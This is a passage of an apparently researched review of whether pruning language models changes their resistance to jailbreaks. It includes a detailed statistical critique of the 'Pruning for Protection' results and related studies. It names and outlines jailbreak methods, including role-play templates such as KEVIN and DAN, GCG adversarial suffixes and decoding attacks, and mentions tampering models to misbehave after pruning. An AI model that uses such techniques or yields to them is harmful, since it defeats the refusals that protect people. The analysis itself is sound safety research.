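# Does unstructured pruning weaken or strengthen a language model's resistance to jailbreaks?

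## How unstructured pruning works and what jailbreak resistance means

Unstructured pruning compresses a trained language model by setting some of its individual weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes, which requires at least five data-centre processors. Pruning lowers these requirements. Developers also train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt, or a manipulation of how the model generates text, that gets such a model to comply anyway. The usual pruning methods aim to preserve a model's output in general and do not specifically protect refusals.

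Researchers disagree about what happens to those refusals. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that removing 10 to 20% of the weights in the attention layers of Llama-2 Chat 7B made the model refuse more jailbreak prompts, but that the gain was gone at 30%. Some other studies found that pruning weakens refusal, especially when it removes a large share of the weights, and others found little change. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, raised the share of successful attacks on Llama-2 chat models from zero to over 90% by removing about 3% of the weights. However, they chose those weights for their role in refusals, which ordinary compression does not do. Researchers have also removed different shares of the weights, from different layers and using different scores, and have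 defined refusal differently, so two experiments can have opposite results without contradicting each other.

### Kinds of pruning, and what a sparsity figure covers

Most of a language model's weights are in its linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of input numbers, or activations, and computes each output as a weighted sum of them. Its weights form a matrix W, where row i holds the weights for output i and the entry W_ij multiplies input j. Some of these matrices are in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and others are in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLP layers), which process each position separately.

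Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a model's weight matrices, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Semi-structured, or N:M, pruning falls between the two. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines it as leaving N non-zero weights in every M consecutive ones, so a 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four.

Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, and the figure means little unless one knows which layers are included. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, pruned all linear layers except the first embedding layer and the final output layer. The pruned layers hold around 99% of a model's weights. In their main experiment, Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers but not the MLP layers, so their 20% sparsity sets a much smaller share of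 the model's weights to zero than 20% would in Sun and colleagues' setup.

Safety tests well above about 60% sparsity mostly measure general damage to the model. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the better pruning methods do limited damage below 60%, while at 70% and above models degrade badly and some collapse. Xu and colleagues stopped at 60% because the generated text deteriorated drastically beyond it.

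### Three criteria for choosing the weights

A pruning criterion is the score used to decide which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning, the oldest of the common methods, scores each weight by its absolute value |W_ij| and removes those with the smallest scores. It needs no data, but it works poorly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B, a model from 2022, kept its accuracy under magnitude pruning only up to about 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%.

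Sun and colleagues trace the trouble to the inputs. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the two quantities:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

Here X_j is the list of values that input j takes over a set of sample texts, and ‖X_j‖₂ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Wanda compares scores only within each row of the matrix, so every output loses the same share of its weights. It doesn't change the remaining weights.

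SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, starts from the layer's output. For each layer it looks for a set of weights to keep, and new values for them, such that the pruned layer gives nearly the same output as the dense (unpruned) layer on the sample texts:

minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖₂² over M and Ŵ

M is a mask of zeros and ones, Ŵ holds the adjusted weights, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Solving this exactly is not feasible for a large layer. SparseGPT approximates the solution by working through the matrix in blocks of 128 columns, removing the weights whose removal would add the least error and adjusting weights further along the row to compensate. Sun and colleagues showed that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores a small stabilising term and the correlations between inputs. The two methods therefore choose weights by related criteria, but SparseGPT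 also adjusts weights it keeps. A change in refusals after SparseGPT can come from removing weights or from adjusting the remaining ones.

The criteria can differ widely in which weights they remove. One example is the row (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1), pruned to 50% sparsity, with the table giving input norms from two hypothetical collections of sample text, A and B.

| Weight | Absolute value | Norm on text A | Wanda score, A | Norm on text B | Wanda score, B |
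|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 6 | 5.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights −0.2 and 0.1 whichever text is used. With text A, Wanda removes 0.1 and 0.9, the largest weight in the row. With text B, it removes −0.2 and 0.1, as magnitude pruning does.

If the four inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the output is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights. On text A, Wanda's choice gives an error of 0.09² + 0.2², or about 0.05, and the magnitude choice gives 1.0² + 0.2² = 1.04. If Wanda prunes with text A and the model then runs on text B, the error is 5.4² + 0.2² = 29.2, because the removed weight of 0.9 would have multiplied a large input. Pruning with text B would have given an error of 0.05. The numbers are invented and the gap is wider than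 one should expect in practice, but in real models too, a weight that contributes little to the output on the sample text can contribute a great deal on other text.

The same row can illustrate SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights. If the fourth input is always exactly twice the third, which is consistent with their norms of 2 and 1, then 0.1 times the fourth input equals 0.2 times the third. SparseGPT can therefore delete the 0.1 and raise the third weight from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing the output.

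### Calibration data

The sample texts are called calibration data. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of text crawled from the web. They chose generic text so that the pruning would involve no data from the test tasks. Sun and colleagues used the same set. Wanda, at least, needs little calibration data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better, and LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity had a perplexity of 7.26 with the full set and 7.66 with a single segment.

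It is less settled how much the kind of calibration text matters. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), an early broad study, concluded that the choice can substantially change how a compressed model performs. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found C4 dependable but not the best option. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) argues that pruned models appear robust to the choice of text because results are averaged over benchmarks. Across 15 text sources, those that were harder for the model to predict tended to preserve general ability better but mathematics and coding worse.

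These results concern average task performance, which can hide changes in a narrow behaviour such as refusal. C4 is generic web text, so it presumably contains few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. If some weights matter mainly in such exchanges, Wanda and SparseGPT may not score them highly enough to keep them when calibrated on C4. Wei and colleagues used this dependence on calibration data to compare two rankings of the weights, one based on harmful requests with refusals and the other on ordinary instructions.

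### Why 2:4 is popular, and why its results may not carry over

Zeros save computation only if the hardware can skip them, and scattered zeros are hard to skip. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, note that unstructured sparsity barely speeds up computation on graphics processors, and sometimes slows it down, even when 95% of the weights are zero. NVIDIA, where they worked, instead built processors around the 2:4 pattern. For each group of four weights, the chip stores two values, each with a two-bit index, and skips the multiplications by zero, which can double the speed of a matrix multiplication. Sun and colleagues measured smaller speed-ups in practice, about 1.6 times in the linear layers of LLaMA-65B and 1.24 times for LLaMA-7B from end to end. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists the formats that the hardware now supports as 1:2, 2:4 and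 4:8, depending on numerical precision, all of which remove exactly half the weights.

A 2:4 model and an unstructured model at 50% sparsity have the same number of zeros, but in different places. Adding four small weights to the row above gives (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, −0.08, 0.02). If half the weights are removed by magnitude, unstructured pruning keeps the first four. 2:4 pruning keeps the two largest in each group of four, so it removes −0.2 and 0.1 but keeps 0.05 and −0.08.

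The cost of that rule shows up in the measurements. Sun and colleagues report these perplexities for Llama-2 7B, where the dense model scores 5.12 and every pruned version has 50% sparsity over the linear layers:

| Criterion | Unstructured | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.89 | 16.48 | 54.59 |
| SparseGPT | 6.51 | 8.12 | 10.17 |
| Wanda | 6.42 | 7.97 | 11.02 |

Pruning degrades larger models less. For Llama-2 70B, Wanda raises perplexity from 3.12 to 3.98 with unstructured pruning and to 5.16 with the 2:4 pattern. However, much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from 7B models, where the 2:4 pattern raises perplexity much more.

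The problem persists in newer models. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 under identical settings and got an average accuracy on reasoning tests of 54.0% for the dense model, 51.6% with a 6:8 pattern and 15.3% with 2:4. Because 6:8 removes only a quarter of the weights and 2:4 removes half, this comparison mixes the effects of pattern and sparsity. The Llama-2 table separates them.

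A drop in refusals after 2:4 pruning may come from the extra damage the pattern does, so unstructured pruning at the same sparsity may not cause the same drop. 2:4 pruning also always removes half the weights, so testing it cannot confirm or refute a claim about removing 10 or 20% of them.

### Refusal training and the ways around it

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests when refusals are the preferred answers.

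Some models received much more of this training than others. According to Hasan and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat went through RLHF for safety, while Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 were fine-tuned without RLHF. If a model seldom refuses harmful requests before pruning, pruning can't reduce its resistance much.

Refusing also takes some competence. According to Wei and colleagues, the model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful, and compose an answer that declines. Pruning could in principle disturb any of these steps, but it could equally disturb the steps that a jailbreak depends on, such as following long, convoluted instructions.

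A plain harmful request asks for the harmful thing directly. It is not a jailbreak, and a well-aligned model nearly always declines it, which makes it a useful baseline. Tests of jailbreak resistance add some form of pressure:

- A hand-written template wraps the request in a fixed text. Hasan and colleagues used ten: four that assign the model a role, such as a character without scruples, three that shift its attention to some other task, and three that claim special privileges for the user. One template works with any request.
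- An optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that a program appends to the request. The best-known program is GCG, which uses the model's gradients (a calculation of how small changes in the input would alter the output) to search step by step for a string that makes compliance likely. The search needs access to the weights of some model, though attackers can try the resulting string on others.
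- A decoding attack can leave the wording of the request alone. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. Under unusual settings, or over several attempts, a compliant answer can turn up that the standard settings would have missed. In their version Wei and colleagues drew five samples per request and left out both the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the markers that normally frame a user's message.

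Jailbreak resistance must be defined for a specific attack, because resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to another. Templates work through the meaning of the text, suffixes exploit a particular model's weights, and decoding attacks exploit answers that the model already gives some probability.

### The two rates

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that counts as answered under a stated scoring rule. The two rates add up to 100% only if the rule counts every response that isn't a refusal as an answer.

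Hasan and colleagues sorted responses into Refused, Incomplete (the model tried, but its answer was irrelevant, inadequate or wrong) and Correct, and counted both Incomplete and Correct responses as successful jailbreaks. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, gives Incomplete responses to 15 and Correct responses to 25. Its attack success rate is 40% by their rule, but 25% if only Correct responses count.

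Wei and colleagues instead called an attack successful when the response contained no phrases typical of a refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also detects refusals by keyword, but its keywords include cautionary language, so an answer with a warning can count as a refusal. Such differences can change a result more than pruning does, so one can't compare percentages from different studies without checking how each study scored responses.

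Neither rate covers harmless requests. A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so a rise in refusals after pruning needs a separate test for over-refusal (declining harmless requests).

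## The experiment that found higher resistance after light pruning

The claim that pruning can make a model safer rests largely on one paper, *Pruning for Protection*. Hasan and colleagues posted it in January 2024 and published a revised version that November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models. They propose moderate pruning as a defence that needs no retraining and adds no computation. Their data show more refusals from one model, Llama-2 Chat 7B, but the increase is less certain and less general than the title suggests.

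### Prompts, models and judge

The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and other unlawful behaviour. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. One template, KEVIN, has the model play an uninhibited forum user of that name who answers any question. In the paper's example, the unpruned Llama-2 Chat adopts the role and suggests combinations of drugs. The pruned model starts its reply with the "KEVIN:" label but then declines.

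The researchers tested Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with about 7 billion weights. They used Wanda to prune each model's attention layers to 10, 20 and 30% sparsity, without fine-tuning afterwards. The paper does not specify the calibration data or the decoding settings.

The researchers had thousands of responses to score, so they used an automatic judge. They labelled 150 responses by hand as Refused, Incomplete or Correct and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on those labels. The judge then labelled another 59 responses correctly. It returned no label in three to five cases per model, and the researchers labelled those by hand. They counted Incomplete responses as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model could not raise its refusal rate just by giving worse answers.

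### Refusals rose up to 20% sparsity and fell at 30%

Hasan and colleagues report that pruning raised Llama-2 Chat's refusals by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. Resistance peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than the unpruned version. Vicuna's resistance increased moderately, and Mistral's hardly at all.

The published paper shows these refusal rates only in charts, and it leaves open whether 8.5% means percentage points or a relative increase. The first version helps here, because Hasan and colleagues listed Llama-2's refusal rate there for every template and category. Averaging over the categories gives the following rates:

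| Template | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 61.8 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 62.2 |
| CHARACTER | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 54.2 |
| CODE | 55.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 36.4 |
| DAN | 41.8 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| GAME | 30.7 | 32.9 | 26.7 | 10.2 |
| KEVIN | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| PERSONGPT | 72.4 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| SIM | 87.1 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 86.2 |
| TOMNJERRY | 48.0 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
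| TRANSLATOR | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All ten templates | 62.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 57.7 |
| No template | 85.8 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 86.7 |

These figures appear to come from models with all linear layers pruned, not just the attention layers. One sign is that the first version gives higher perplexities at the same nominal sparsity. Vicuna starts at 6.902 in both versions, but at 30% sparsity it reaches 7.288 in the first and 7.163 in the published one. Another sign is a Llama-2 model with 10% sparsity that Wang released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its description in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* doesn't say that pruning was limited to attention layers, and its benchmark scores match the first version's.

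If so, pruning all layers to 20% sparsity raised refusals by 6.4 percentage points, from 62.5% to 68.9%. The published paper reports that pruning only the attention layers worked better. The 8.5% increase from attention-only pruning must therefore mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 8.5% would be only 5.3 points. Llama-2's refusal rate would then have risen from about 62% to about 71%.

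The gain at 20% was similar across categories of harm, ranging from 5 to 8 points. The dense model refused unusually few misinformation prompts (38%), and the pruned model refused 46%. The gain varied much more across templates. Refusals rose for nine of the ten, but AIM alone accounted for a third of the net increase.

At 30% pruning, refusals fell by 19 points for CODE, 20 for GAME and 31 for TOMNJERRY, but rose by 12 for DAN and 14 for PERSONGPT. The average decline therefore comes from a few templates rather than a general loss of refusal. Hasan and colleagues mention that the more complex templates, GAME and TOMNJERRY, tended to produce less informative and less malicious answers than simple ones such as KEVIN. Some of the lost refusals may have become failed attempts that the scoring rule counts as jailbreaks.

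Without any template (last row of the table), the dense Llama-2 model refused 193 of the 225 tasks, and only 25 of the 45 about misinformation. It therefore needed no jailbreak to comply with some of the test set. It refused more often with the TRANSLATOR and SIM templates than with the bare requests, so those templates did not work as jailbreaks on this model.

### How much of the model 20% sparsity removes

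In the main experiment, 20% sparsity means 20% of the attention weights. Llama-2 7B consists of 32 blocks, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. The count for one block is:

attention: 4 × 4,096² ≈ 67.1 million weights

MLP: 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 ≈ 135.3 million weights

attention share: 67.1 / (67.1 + 135.3) ≈ 33%

Attention-only pruning at 20% thus removes 20% of a third of the weights in the linear layers, or 6.6%. That is 6.4% of the whole model, including the embedding and output layers. The usual pruning tools, set to 20%, remove about three times as many weights.

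An appendix to the published paper compares three ways of pruning Llama-2 Chat to 20%. Pruning only the attention layers gave the highest resistance, ahead of pruning only the MLP layers and of pruning everything. The three models did not lose equal numbers of weights, however:

| Layers pruned to 20% | Share of linear-layer weights removed |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 6.6% |
| MLP only | 13.4% |
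| All linear layers | 20% |

The most resistant model had also lost the fewest weights, so we can't tell whether the difference came from where the weights were removed or how many were removed. A rough way to separate the two is to compare 30% sparsity in the attention layers with 10% sparsity in all linear layers, since both remove about 10% of the linear weights. The attention-only model at 30% refused less often than the dense model, whereas the all-layer model at 10% refused 3.5 points more often. Location therefore seems to matter, and heavy pruning concentrated in the attention layers may do more harm than the same number of zeros spread through the model. But this comparison combines figures from two versions of the paper and has only one pruned model on each side.

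Hasan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of pruning depends on how safe the model was beforehand, because Llama-2, the model with the most safety training, gained the most and Mistral, the least resistant, gained nothing. That may be right, but by the same arithmetic, they also pruned Mistral much more lightly than Llama-2. According to Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 attention sparsity 20*, Mistral uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights. Its attention layers hold only about 19% of its linear weights, so 20% sparsity there removes less than 4% of the total.

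At 20% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity rose only from 5.938 to 5.941, while Llama-2's rose from 6.943 to 7.158. Since pruning barely altered Mistral, it would be expected to refuse about as often as before. Vicuna is a better comparison for Llama-2 because it derives from the original LLaMA, which has the same layer sizes as Llama-2 7B. Vicuna started from a much lower refusal rate than Llama-2 and gained less, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

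### What pruning cost in general ability

Hasan and colleagues also ran the pruned models on standard benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and AltQA of questions about numbers that the model has to find in a document of about 2,000 tokens. For Llama-2 Chat with pruned attention layers they report:

| Test | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
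| MMLU (%) | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
| GSM8K (%) | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
| AltQA (%) | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 6.943 | 7.019 | 7.158 | 7.259 |

At 20% sparsity, the model's GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points, or about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. At 30%, it solved about 56 fewer problems than the dense model, losing more than a fifth of the dense model's correct answers, and it also did worse on AltQA. Refusals and math accuracy declined at the same sparsity, although perplexity on ordinary text had hardly changed.

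Vicuna's scores fell similarly. Its MMLU score dropped from 48.14% to 47.39% at 20% pruning and 47.04% at 30%, while its already low GSM8K score dropped from 6.37% to 5.91% and then 4.55%. Mistral's scores barely changed. At 30% pruning, its MMLU score had fallen from 60.78% to 60.49%, and its GSM8K score had risen slightly.

The researchers infer that reduced understanding does not explain why the pruned Llama-2 and Vicuna refused more often. They attribute the increase to a regularising effect, in which pruning makes a model less responsive to unusual input, and support this with analyses of attention patterns, perplexity and a simple regression model. The benchmark results at 20% sparsity do rule out a large general loss of ability. But the benchmarks don't test whether a model can sustain a role or follow long, artificial instructions, which jailbreak templates rely on. A slight loss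 of those abilities could make a model drop the role and refuse without noticeably lowering its MMLU score.

### How much of the gain could be chance

The 2,250 prompts combine 225 tasks with ten templates, so they are not independent trials. If they were, the margin of error on the 6.4-point gain from all-layer pruning would be about 2.8 points either way. The actual uncertainty is probably larger. If pruning happens to weaken the effect of the AIM template, for example, refusals rise for many of its 225 prompts at once, which is closer to one observation than to 225.

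A more cautious calculation treats the ten templates as the sample. In the table above, the average rise at 20% sparsity is 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 12 points. A sign test gives p = 0.02, the probability that nine or more of ten templates would move in the same direction by chance. So the gain probably isn't due to the particular templates used, but its size is very uncertain. The published paper has no comparable table for attention-only pruning, so one can't repeat the calculation for the 8.5-point figure.

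The same method casts more doubt on the decline at 30% pruning. Resistance fell by an average of 4.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 5.5. Resistance collapsed on three templates and improved markedly on two, so a different set of ten templates could have produced an average on either side of zero. The evidence that resistance rises and then falls is therefore weaker than the charts suggest, at least for all-layer pruning, but responses to individual templates did become erratic at 30%.

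These intervals also leave out variation from the choice of calibration text. Hasan and colleagues appear to have made one pruned model for each setting, one of which is public as wang7776's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf-20-attention-sparsity*. With a different calibration sample, Wanda would have zeroed a somewhat different set of weights, and nobody knows how much that would have changed the refusal rate. The large swings between 20 and 30% sparsity for TOMNJERRY and GAME suggest that refusals under a single template can depend heavily on which weights are missing. Pruning the same model several times with different calibration samples would have measured this variation with little computation.

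The researchers also chose their main experiment after seeing the results. They tried pruning three groups of layers and settled on attention-only pruning after finding that it gave the largest gain. They seem to have used the same prompts for this choice and for the final result. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect, so the 8.5 points are probably somewhat too high. The 6.4 points from the first version are less affected, because that version already relied on all-layer pruning.

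Errors by the judge are a smaller concern. The judge labeled all 59 validation examples correctly, but a judge that mislabels 5% of responses would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. It could be higher on ordinary responses, because the researchers picked the validation examples by hand to cover every category and template. But if the judge makes the same kinds of error on the dense and pruned models, the errors shrink the measured difference between them. A 5% error rate could produce the whole 8.5-point gain only if nearly all the errors made the dense model look less resistant and the pruned model look more resistant.

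### Missing test for over-refusal

A greater gap in the evidence is that Hasan and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests. Pruning may have made Llama-2 better at recognising harmful requests hidden in a template, or more likely to refuse odd-looking prompts, or more likely to refuse prompts of any kind. Any of these changes would raise the refusal rate on the 2,250 prompts.

The standard benchmarks give little information about over-refusal. In most of them, software compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, so the model cannot refuse. GSM8K and AltQA require written answers, so a model that refused everything would have failed them. But neither contains the kind of request that usually triggers over-refusal, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

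The most informative control would have been 225 harmless tasks in the same ten templates. If the pruned model also refused those more often, the templates themselves would be triggering refusals, and the gain in safety would come with more refusals of legitimate role-play and other unusual prompts. This is a real possibility because the researchers argue that pruned models are more sensitive to the artificial language of jailbreak templates, which is the same whether the task is harmful or not.

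### The test with GCG

GCG searches for its suffix on the model under attack, so it adapts to whatever pruning has changed, unlike the templates, which people wrote without reference to the pruned models. Hasan and colleagues ran GCG separately against the dense Llama-2 Chat and four pruned versions, for 500 steps on each request, and labelled the results by hand. To limit the computation, they used only the first ten requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

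| Sparsity | Successful attacks out of 10 | Reported p-value against dense |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 | |
| 10% | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.00 |

The paper calls the result at 30% a statistically significant improvement. The reported p-values match those of a pooled z-test, which compares two proportions by way of the normal distribution. For four successes against none, the calculation is:

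pooled success rate: (4 + 0) / 20 = 0.2

standard error: √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/10 + 1/10)) ≈ 0.179

z = 0.4 / 0.179 ≈ 2.24, which gives p ≈ 0.025

The normal distribution is a poor approximation with only four successes in total. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of distributing four successes over twenty attacks, gives p ≈ 0.09. A paired test is even more suitable because all the models received the same ten requests. Only four requests had different outcomes on the dense model and the 30% model, all in the same direction. If pruning had no effect, all four would differ in the same direction one time in eight, so p = 0.125.

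The researchers compared four pruned models with the dense one, so the usual correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0125 for any one of them. Even the z-test's p-value of 0.025 is too high.

The pattern is also hard to explain as an effect of pruning. GCG attacks succeeded on four or five of the ten requests at 0, 10 and 20% sparsity, on none at 30%, and on four at 40%. The researchers suggest that protection against GCG peaks at a higher sparsity than protection against templates because GCG is a more efficient attack. This explanation would be more convincing if the success rate had fallen gradually towards 30%, but at 20%, where resistance to templates was highest, GCG succeeded as often against the pruned model as against the dense one. With only ten requests, the test neither establishes a benefit from pruning nor rules one out.

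### The test with AdvBench tasks

Hasan and colleagues also put the AdvBench requests into their ten templates. AdvBench has 520 requests and the paper counts 5,720 prompts, which is eleven per request, so the total apparently includes each request without a template. Llama-2 Chat refused nearly all of them:

| Sparsity | Refused | Not refused | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5,699 | 21 | 0.37% |
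| 10% | 5,704 | 16 | 0.28% |
| 20% | 5,706 | 14 | 0.24% |
| 30% | 5,695 | 25 | 0.44% |

The order is the same as in the main experiment, with the best result at 20% and the worst at 30%, and the paper presents this as similar to the earlier finding. But the differences are tiny. If the 35 failures at 0 and 20% had been divided between the two models at random, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 30% of the time. Even the gap between 14 failures at 20% and 25 at 30% could be due to chance, and it would be weaker evidence still if the failures cluster on a few requests. The dense model was already so resistant that pruning could hardly improve it.

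In the same templates, the dense model refused 62.5% of the researchers' own tasks from the main experiment and more than 99% of AdvBench's. This 37-point difference is several times the effect of pruning. Llama-2 also answered many of the researchers' tasks without any template, so a likely reason for the difference is that their set contains many borderline requests, which a model could easily either answer or refuse. A small shift in the model's general tendency to refuse would affect the results on those requests without showing up on AdvBench. The gain in the main experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how pruning affects responses to plainly dangerous requests, which the model already refuses almost every time.

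### What stands, and whether anyone has repeated it

After these corrections, there is still reasonable evidence that light Wanda pruning made Llama-2 Chat 7B refuse more of these template prompts. The increase was probably several percentage points, though perhaps as little as one, and it appeared in both versions of the paper and in all five categories of harm. Removing up to 20% of the linear weights did not lower this model's overall refusal rate, which is evidence against the idea that pruning always weakens refusal. It is unclear whether the extra refusals made the model safer or merely more reluctant, or whether another calibration sample would have produced them. Mistral showed no gain, and the results with GCG and AdvBench add almost no evidence.

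No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Later researchers reused the prompts on models pruned to 50% sparsity, far above the range in which Hasan and colleagues saw higher resistance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, from April 2026, reports less harmful output after pruning under five further kinds of attack, including adversarial suffixes and translation into other languages. It averages its results over three random seeds, which the 2024 experiment did not do. However, the pruning targets weights involved in harmful answers, so the results can't show how ordinary compression affects resistance.

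The closest recent figures for ordinary pruning at 20% sparsity come from Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025). *Fewer Weights, More Problems* studied how an attacker could prepare a model to misbehave once someone prunes it. As a baseline, the researchers pruned an untampered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers to 300 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as harmful compliance. The unpruned model complied with 7.7% of the requests, and the versions at 20% sparsity complied with 8.0 to 9.3%.

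That is a difference of one to five answers out of 300, well within chance. Egashira and colleagues pruned every linear layer and used requests without the ten templates, so their baseline is closest to the bare requests in the first version of the 2024 paper. In that version, pruning all layers to 20% raised refusals from 193 to 201 out of 225, which is also within chance. So neither Llama-2 nor Qwen2.5 changed much on bare harmful requests at this sparsity. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model newer than Llama-2 also refuses more requests in jailbreak templates after light pruning.

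## Studies that found lost or unchanged safety after pruning

Several research groups have concluded that pruning makes language models less safe, but most of them measured toxicity, bias, ethics or robustness rather than resistance to jailbreaks. They also usually tested higher sparsity, and in some cases only the 2:4 pattern, so their results are compatible with the rise in refusals that Hasan and colleagues saw at 10 to 20% sparsity. A later group reused Hasan and colleagues' jailbreak prompts and found that pruned versions of Llama-2 gave safe answers more often, but heavily pruned versions of Vicuna did so less often.

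### The same jailbreak prompts at 20 and 50% sparsity

The closest thing to a replication is Li, Wang and Duan's *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (March 2026). They ran the 2,250 template prompts on Llama-2 Chat 7B and Vicuna 1.5 7B. They pruned each model to 20% and 50% sparsity with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, and tested every version with and without a safety prompt, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests.

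They scored responses with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The tables below give the share of safe responses, along with two tests of ability. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, and OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions. These are the results for Llama-2 Chat, in per cent:

| Version | Safe, no safety prompt | Safe, with safety prompt | RTE | OpenBookQA |
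|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.6 | 90.2 | 69.7 | 33.2 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 71.2 | 91.7 | 67.5 | 33.6 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 74.3 | 94.7 | 70.0 | 35.2 |
| Wanda, 20% | 72.0 | 94.4 | 68.6 | 35.0 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 75.3 | 98.4 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 73.4 | 93.6 | 63.5 | 30.0 |
| Wanda, 50% | 75.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 | 29.4 |

Without the safety prompt, pruning raised the share of safe responses by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points at 20% sparsity and by 3.8 to 5.7 points at 50%. Even if the 2,250 prompts were independent, the margin of error on each difference would be about 2.7 points, so the gains from magnitude pruning and Wanda at 20% could be due to chance. Wanda's 2.4-point gain is less than half the 6.4-point gain in the first version of the 2024 paper for the same model, prompts, criterion and sparsity, but it is within the earlier figure's wide range of uncertainty.

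With the safety prompt, every pruned version again scored higher than the dense model, by 1.5 to 8.2 points. Adding the safety prompt to the dense model raised its score by 20.6 points. All twelve comparisons favour the pruned models, but they are not fully independent because they rely on only two dense scores. If one of those happened to be low, all six pruned versions in its column would look better. The table also has no error bars. Li and colleagues separately tested their own pruning method on a vision-language model and found that safety varied much more between calibration samples at 50% sparsity than at 20%.

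The ability scores hardly changed at 20% sparsity, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the gains there. At 50%, accuracy on RTE, where guessing scores about 50%, fell by 6 to 13 points. Magnitude pruning did the most damage and also produced the highest shares of safe responses. Llama Guard only classifies responses as harmful or not, so muddled or irrelevant responses usually count as safe. Hasan and colleagues counted them as successful jailbreaks. This difference in scoring may explain why Hasan and colleagues found less resistance than in the dense model at 30% sparsity, while Li and colleagues found more at 50%.

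Vicuna's results point the other way:

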